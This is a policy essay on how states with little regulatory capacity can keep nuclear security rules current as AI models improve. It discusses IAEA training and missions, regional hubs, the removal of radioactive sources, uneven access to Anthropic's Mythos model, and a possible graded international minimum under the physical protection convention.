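NTI thinks potentially dozens of countries are interested in nuclear energy for the first time and may lack regulatory capacity, experience and a security culture. Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, writes that many countries pursuing nuclear power have neither the regulations nor the trained workforce for strong security. Neakrase is a senior director at NTI, so the two accounts are not independent.

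NTI also publishes a Nuclear Security Index, which scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material and facilities. According to Neakrase, the 2020 and 2023 editions recorded a marked decline in progress. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025) describes states' commitment more positively, but the IAEA depends on those states and has reason to be diplomatic. Even a good score in the 2023 Index would reveal little about a country's readiness for today's AI models.

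The IAEA's training calendar is better evidence of what states still need to learn. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) lists 14 courses and workshops on computer security for the year to June 2025. Eight taught the fundamentals and three taught officials how to draft computer security regulations. Only one each covered industrial control systems, inspections and incident response. A state still learning to write its first computer security rules is far from ready to revise them every few months.

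In the same year, the IAEA helped 13 states develop laws and regulations for nuclear security. They included Uganda and Viet Nam, both of which plan to build nuclear power plants.

### Three invented states

The table below, based on IAEA guidance, shows three hypothetical states. The first has no nuclear industry, only radioactive sources in hospitals and factories. The second is building its first power reactor. The third has many reactors and stores plutonium.

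| | Medical and industrial sources only | First reactor under construction | Large nuclear industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A list for every site: locked room, alarm, staff checks, a named person in charge | A list for the building site and office computers, and a design basis threat for the plant | Required results where the stakes are high, with some prescribed measures everywhere |
| What the state grades | Sources, by how badly they could injure someone | Fuel, by type and quantity, and plant functions, by what sabotage could release | Fuel and plant functions, collections of documents, and AI used inside plants |
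| What it tests | Whether police arrive in time after an inspector sets off the alarm unannounced | The design before the state signs the contract, and the guards and computers before fuel arrives | Guards in regular mock attacks, and computers through constant monitoring and hired attackers |
| Who watches AI developers | One named official, who receives warnings from a regional group | Two or three people in the national cyber agency, helped by the regulator in the supplier's country | A government body that tests models and meets developers regularly |
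| How often it reviews requirements | Every two years, and within a month of a serious warning | Every year, and before each stage of construction | Every year, after any AI test that reaches a set trigger, and continuously for software repairs |

The first state can rely on a list without treating every radioactive source alike. In its guide on these sources, the IAEA groups them by the injury they could cause. It suggests daily checks that the most dangerous ones are still there, weekly checks for the next group and monthly checks for the third. An inspector needs little training to look through the records of these checks.

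AI affects this state mostly through deception. Case Lackner and Kara warn that a model could help an attacker pose as a trusted supplier. A hospital might receive a faultless email saying that the manufacturer will collect an old radiotherapy source on Thursday. The regulator can add an item to its checklist requiring staff to call the supplier on a number they already have before they hand over a source. The item takes minutes to write and works however convincing the email is.

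Case Lackner and Kara suggest five priorities for national regulators: managing data, analysing safety and security as one system, computer security, the supply chain, and attempts to deceive staff. A small state can start on the last two with measures as simple as the phone call. This state has no plant, so it does not need to analyse a whole plant as one system, which would take far more expertise.

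The second state does have to analyse one, because sabotage of a power reactor could do great harm even though its fresh fuel is only Category III. It should use its few experts before it signs the contract, while a cable route can still be changed on a drawing. Neakrase suggests that newcomers tell suppliers early that security will be a priority in comparing designs, since building it in costs operators less than adding it later. The buyer will have to insist on this itself, because NTI (2025) reports that a set of voluntary principles for reactor suppliers, led by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has ceased to function.

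When a newcomer buys a common design, an attacker may learn a lot about its site from information about other sites with the same design or layout, as Case Lackner and Kara point out. The state can't remove this risk, because even if it keeps every document secret, another country may have published the standard layout years ago. It is safer to assume that attackers know the layout, and to vary what the operator controls, such as guard posts, patrol times and the routes that alarm signals take.

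The third state can run the full dynamic system, though Sellafield shows that an operator can lack expertise that its country has. The third state's testing body is also useful to the other two states if it shares its warnings.

### Having less to protect

A state needs fewer experts if it holds smaller stocks of dangerous material. Fifteen countries gave up their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material between 2010 and 2016, when world leaders held four Nuclear Security Summits. Neakrase writes that only two more have done so since. NTI names Nigeria and Poland as countries that eliminated their highly enriched uranium after pledging to use less of it. Once the uranium is gone, no one can use AI to help steal it from that country, and the regulator no longer has to update the measures that protected it.

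States can do the same with radioactive sources. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA helped remove nine disused high-activity sources from one state and was working to remove twelve more from six states. It is also helping Ghana and Malaysia dispose of sources in boreholes, where they stay permanently underground. Hospitals can also replace some sources with X-ray machines or accelerators, which contain nothing radioactive to steal.

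Removal is slow, judging by those figures, and the material is more vulnerable during transport. Nor is removal an option for a state that wants a reactor. But for a country with a few old sources in a storeroom, it is probably a better use of money than any amount of AI monitoring.

### What help the IAEA gives

States have to ask for the IAEA's help, which it describes as assistance with a duty that rests entirely with them. The IAEA gives these figures for July 2024 to June 2025:

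| Help | What the state gets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| International Physical Protection Advisory Service | Foreign specialists compare its protection with treaties and IAEA guidance | 5 missions |
| Mission on regulating radioactive sources | Advice on setting up or improving a regulator | 3 missions |
| International Nuclear Security Advisory Service | Advice on finding and handling material that has escaped official control | 1 mission |
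| Integrated Nuclear Security Sustainability Plan | A review of the national plan that sets out what it needs and who will help | 15 reviews |
| Training | Courses and workshops | 144 events |

The IAEA's physical protection missions are the closest thing a small state can get to an expert second opinion. The agency has carried out more than 100 since 1996, over half of them since 2011. At five missions a year, it would take eight years to visit forty states. Mission teams also compare what they find with IAEA guidance whose main recommendations date from 2011, so a good result would not prove that a site is ready for attackers who use AI.

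Some of the training covers skills that a dynamic system needs. That year the IAEA held seven workshops on threat assessment and the design basis threat, four of them for single countries: Sri Lanka, Moldova, Cameroon and Uzbekistan. The IAEA tests trainees before and after selected courses and surveys them six months later. The tests and surveys can show whether trainees learned something and say they use it, but not whether their sites are safer. A regulator with two trained specialists also loses half its expertise if one of them resigns.

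In June 2025 the IAEA also put a self-assessment questionnaire online. A state can fill it in without waiting years for a mission, but its officials may miss weaknesses they haven't been trained to look for.

Money is the other limit. The IAEA's nuclear security office relies almost entirely on voluntary contributions, which the US House resolution *119 HRES 1210* calls unpredictable. A country spending ten years building a reactor can't be sure that the agency's courses and missions will still have funding in year six.

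The IAEA organises this work in four-year plans. It intended to submit the 2026–2029 plan to its Board of Governors in September 2025, after consulting member states. AI models will change a great deal in that time, but a four-year plan is still useful because it can fund teachers and missions for the whole period, provided the teachers are free to change what they teach.

In 2025 the IAEA approved a research project on the computer security of AI in nuclear facilities. The project is due to develop ways of finding weaknesses, tools for assessing security, and training. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* reports that research organisations in every member state could apply until the end of November 2025. The project will help the state building a reactor more than the one that has only radioactive sources. It mainly covers AI that operators install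 rather than AI that attackers use, which was the threat in the 2025 workshops.

### Sharing the work of watching AI

Part of every threat assessment is the same in every country, because a new model's capabilities don't depend on where somebody runs it. States can share that part openly and keep to themselves the part that differs by country, which covers who might use the model and against which site.

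Ten small regulators that would each set aside half a post to follow AI could pool the money and employ five full-time analysts, instead of having ten people who also do other work. Neakrase proposes regional hubs for assessing risk and mentions existing bodies that could support regional work, including the African Commission on Nuclear Energy and a network of nuclear regulators in South-East Asia. Neakrase also notes that, in global meetings, some countries see nuclear security as an imposition or a barrier to peaceful nuclear technology. These countries may listen more readily to a warning from their neighbours.

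Regional cooperation is also attractive because global groups have been unreliable. NTI reports that the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism stopped working because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together. A new forum has replaced it. Another group, the Nuclear Security Contact Group, which officials set up to continue the work of the summits, is dormant.

Regulators can share technical reviews too. In October 2024 the IAEA announced a working group on the security of small modular reactors, which aims to develop common ways of reviewing them, including their computer security. A state new to nuclear power could then use much of another regulator's review of the same design, but it would still have to work out how long its own guards take to arrive.

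A hub would also make direct contact with AI developers more realistic. Case Lackner and Kara suggest that civil society organisations with links to both fields could host the regular meetings they recommend. A developer is unlikely to meet a hundred regulators one by one, and a regulator with eight staff can't keep sending someone to meetings. One analyst could attend for ten states, then send each of them two pages on what the new model can do, what to check and by when. However, the hosts would have to admit these shared analysts, and informal meetings have no rules on whom to invite.

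A small state can also use a checklist that somebody else maintains, so it doesn't have to employ anyone to edit it. For example, a regulator could require hospitals and office networks to fix the flaws listed in CISA's public catalogue of exploited software flaws, which changes almost daily. The state would be copying American priorities, and it would need its own rule for machines that run a reactor or treat patients, where a failed repair can do harm. It should also decide in advance what to do if CISA stops updating the catalogue.

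### Who was given Claude Mythos Preview?

The best AI tools for finding weaknesses have not reached all states at the same time. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first.

*Claude Mythos* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, still had no access to Mythos on 28 April 2026, although Anthropic had already briefed the Bank of England. At the start of June, Anthropic decided to give access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, which would be the first EU body to receive it (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

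The programme then grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power and water. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that each first had to meet the company's security requirements. The condition is sensible for such a dangerous tool, but it favours organisations that already have good security staff.

Anthropic did not publish a list of the new members. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists 14 countries. Seven are EU members (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others are Switzerland, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. It also lists NATO among the organisations. Ten of the 14 countries run nuclear power plants, and none of the other four is building its first. The IAEA reviewed the support plans of 15 states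 in the year to June 2025, including Ghana, Lesotho and Paraguay, but none of the 14 countries was among them.

A country's name on the list means only that some organisation there had access. That organisation could be a phone company, and outsiders can't tell whether any nuclear operator was included. Anthropic also said it wanted to expand access much further geographically.

Even members could lose access. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, on national security grounds (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Some early testers kept access to Mythos Preview, including Cisco and Dragos, an American company that protects industrial control systems. ENISA lost its access less than three weeks after the news that it would join (Constantin's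 *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026)).

Later that month the department let organisations on a list attached to its letter use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The restrictions on Anthropic's models ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that the order had covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

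Schoemaker concludes in *The Off-Switch Problem* that a foreign government can cut users off overnight, even though they have no say in its decisions. A regulator should therefore not write a rule that operators can follow only with one foreign company's model.

States outside the programme still gain something from it. Its members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and when a software maker fixes one, every customer can install the fix. A hospital in Lesotho may well use the same operating system as a bank in London. But nobody in the programme was checking Lesotho's own networks or reading its public documents for clues.

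The larger disadvantage is timing. The first members had Mythos Preview from about April. After Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, any state or attacker with the hardware could run a comparable model. Members had up to seven months to find and fix their weaknesses before then, while everyone else started at the same time as the attackers.

Developers could reduce this gap without giving the model to more people. A trusted team, perhaps at a regional hub, could run it for states that can't meet the security requirements, then give each state only its own results. Small states would have to trust that team with a list of their weaknesses, and some would refuse.

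### National choice or a common minimum?

States guard their freedom to make their own decisions about nuclear security. In September 2026, Iran (2026) told the IAEA's Board that responsibility for nuclear security "rests exclusively with each State" and that the agency must help on request. The IAEA takes almost the same position on responsibility. At a Board meeting in March, the EU (2026) stressed the agency's central role, but the agency can have a central role in advice and training while states make the decisions.

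There are good practical reasons to let each state choose its own rules. A government knows which armed groups operate in its territory, whether its police can reach a site in ten minutes, and how many engineers it can hire. A uniform rule might force a country with three old radioactive sources to buy defences against a threat that only a plutonium store faces. Neakrase calls a one-size-fits-all approach ineffective. A state that regards a rule as foreign may also adopt it on paper and ignore it.

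The main argument for a common minimum is that an attacker can choose the weakest site. Suppose ten sites in ten countries hold the same material, and a thief has a 1 per cent chance of success at each of nine sites and a 20 per cent chance at the tenth. If thieves can't tell the sites apart, they pick at random and succeed 2.9 per cent of the time on average. If they learn from an AI model which site is weak, they succeed 20 per cent of the time, almost seven times as often, although no site has become easier to enter.

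If the nine strong sites halve their risk, the thief still has a 20 per cent chance at the weak one. If the weak site instead cuts its risk to 5 per cent, the thief's best chance falls to 5 per cent. The experts in the 2025 workshops expected AI to help most with choosing targets and planning, so the case for strengthening the weakest site grows as models improve.

The example assumes that thieves can travel anywhere and that every site has what they want. In practice, groups often have roots in one region, and most sites hold no plutonium. An international minimum therefore also has to be graded, so that sites that pose the same danger meet the same standard. The minimum matters most for Category I material, because a bomb made from stolen plutonium could go off in any country, and people there had no say in how well the plutonium was guarded. Sabotage mainly harms the state that chose the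 protection, though radiation can cross borders, so the case for an international minimum is weaker. It is weaker still for most hospital sources.

A minimum of this kind already exists in the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the only binding international agreement that requires states to protect nuclear material and facilities. Every party must maintain an appropriate system for the material and facilities under its jurisdiction that aims to prevent theft and sabotage, find and recover missing material quickly, and limit the radiation harm if sabotage succeeds. Each party must pass the necessary laws and name a regulator. It must also make theft and sabotage crimes, prosecute or extradite suspects, and cooperate with other states when material goes missing.

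The convention also lists twelve principles, which parties must apply as far as is "reasonable and practicable". One is the graded approach, and another is that a state should base its protection on its current evaluation of the threat. Every party therefore already has a qualified legal duty to grade its protection and keep up with the threat. A state that last assessed its threats in 2019 would struggle to show that its evaluation is current.

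The convention's minimum requirements are low in other respects too. It sets no number of guards, no delay time and no deadline for reviewing the threat. Its most specific measures cover material in international transport. It has no inspectors and no fines, and a party may leave out material that it reasonably decides does not need the full system. Its protection duties don't cover hospital sources such as cobalt-60, because these are not nuclear material. A code of conduct covers those sources, and the IAEA reports that 153 states had politically committed to follow it by June 2025.

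When the parties meet in Vienna in April 2027 to review the convention, they could clarify what "current" means. They could agree, for example, that every threat evaluation should have a date, take account of what public AI models can do, and be less than two years old. A state with few experts could meet that standard with a notice from a regional hub and a day's discussion among its own officials. NTI similarly wants the revised IAEA recommendations to identify the elements that must be consistent in all states with nuclear activities.

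Agreement will be difficult. In 2024, ministers at the IAEA's nuclear security conference failed for the first time to agree on a declaration, though the convention's parties had agreed on a joint document in 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Neakrase suggests that if consensus fails again, smaller groups of willing states could make joint commitments, as they did at the summits. Countries that sell reactors would be a useful group because they can write a minimum standard into the contract.

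A higher minimum also costs money, and the weakest site is often in a country with little to spare. In the ten-site example, the other nine countries can reduce the risk of theft more by paying to protect the tenth site than by improving protection at their own. So they have a selfish reason to fund the IAEA's nuclear security work more steadily.
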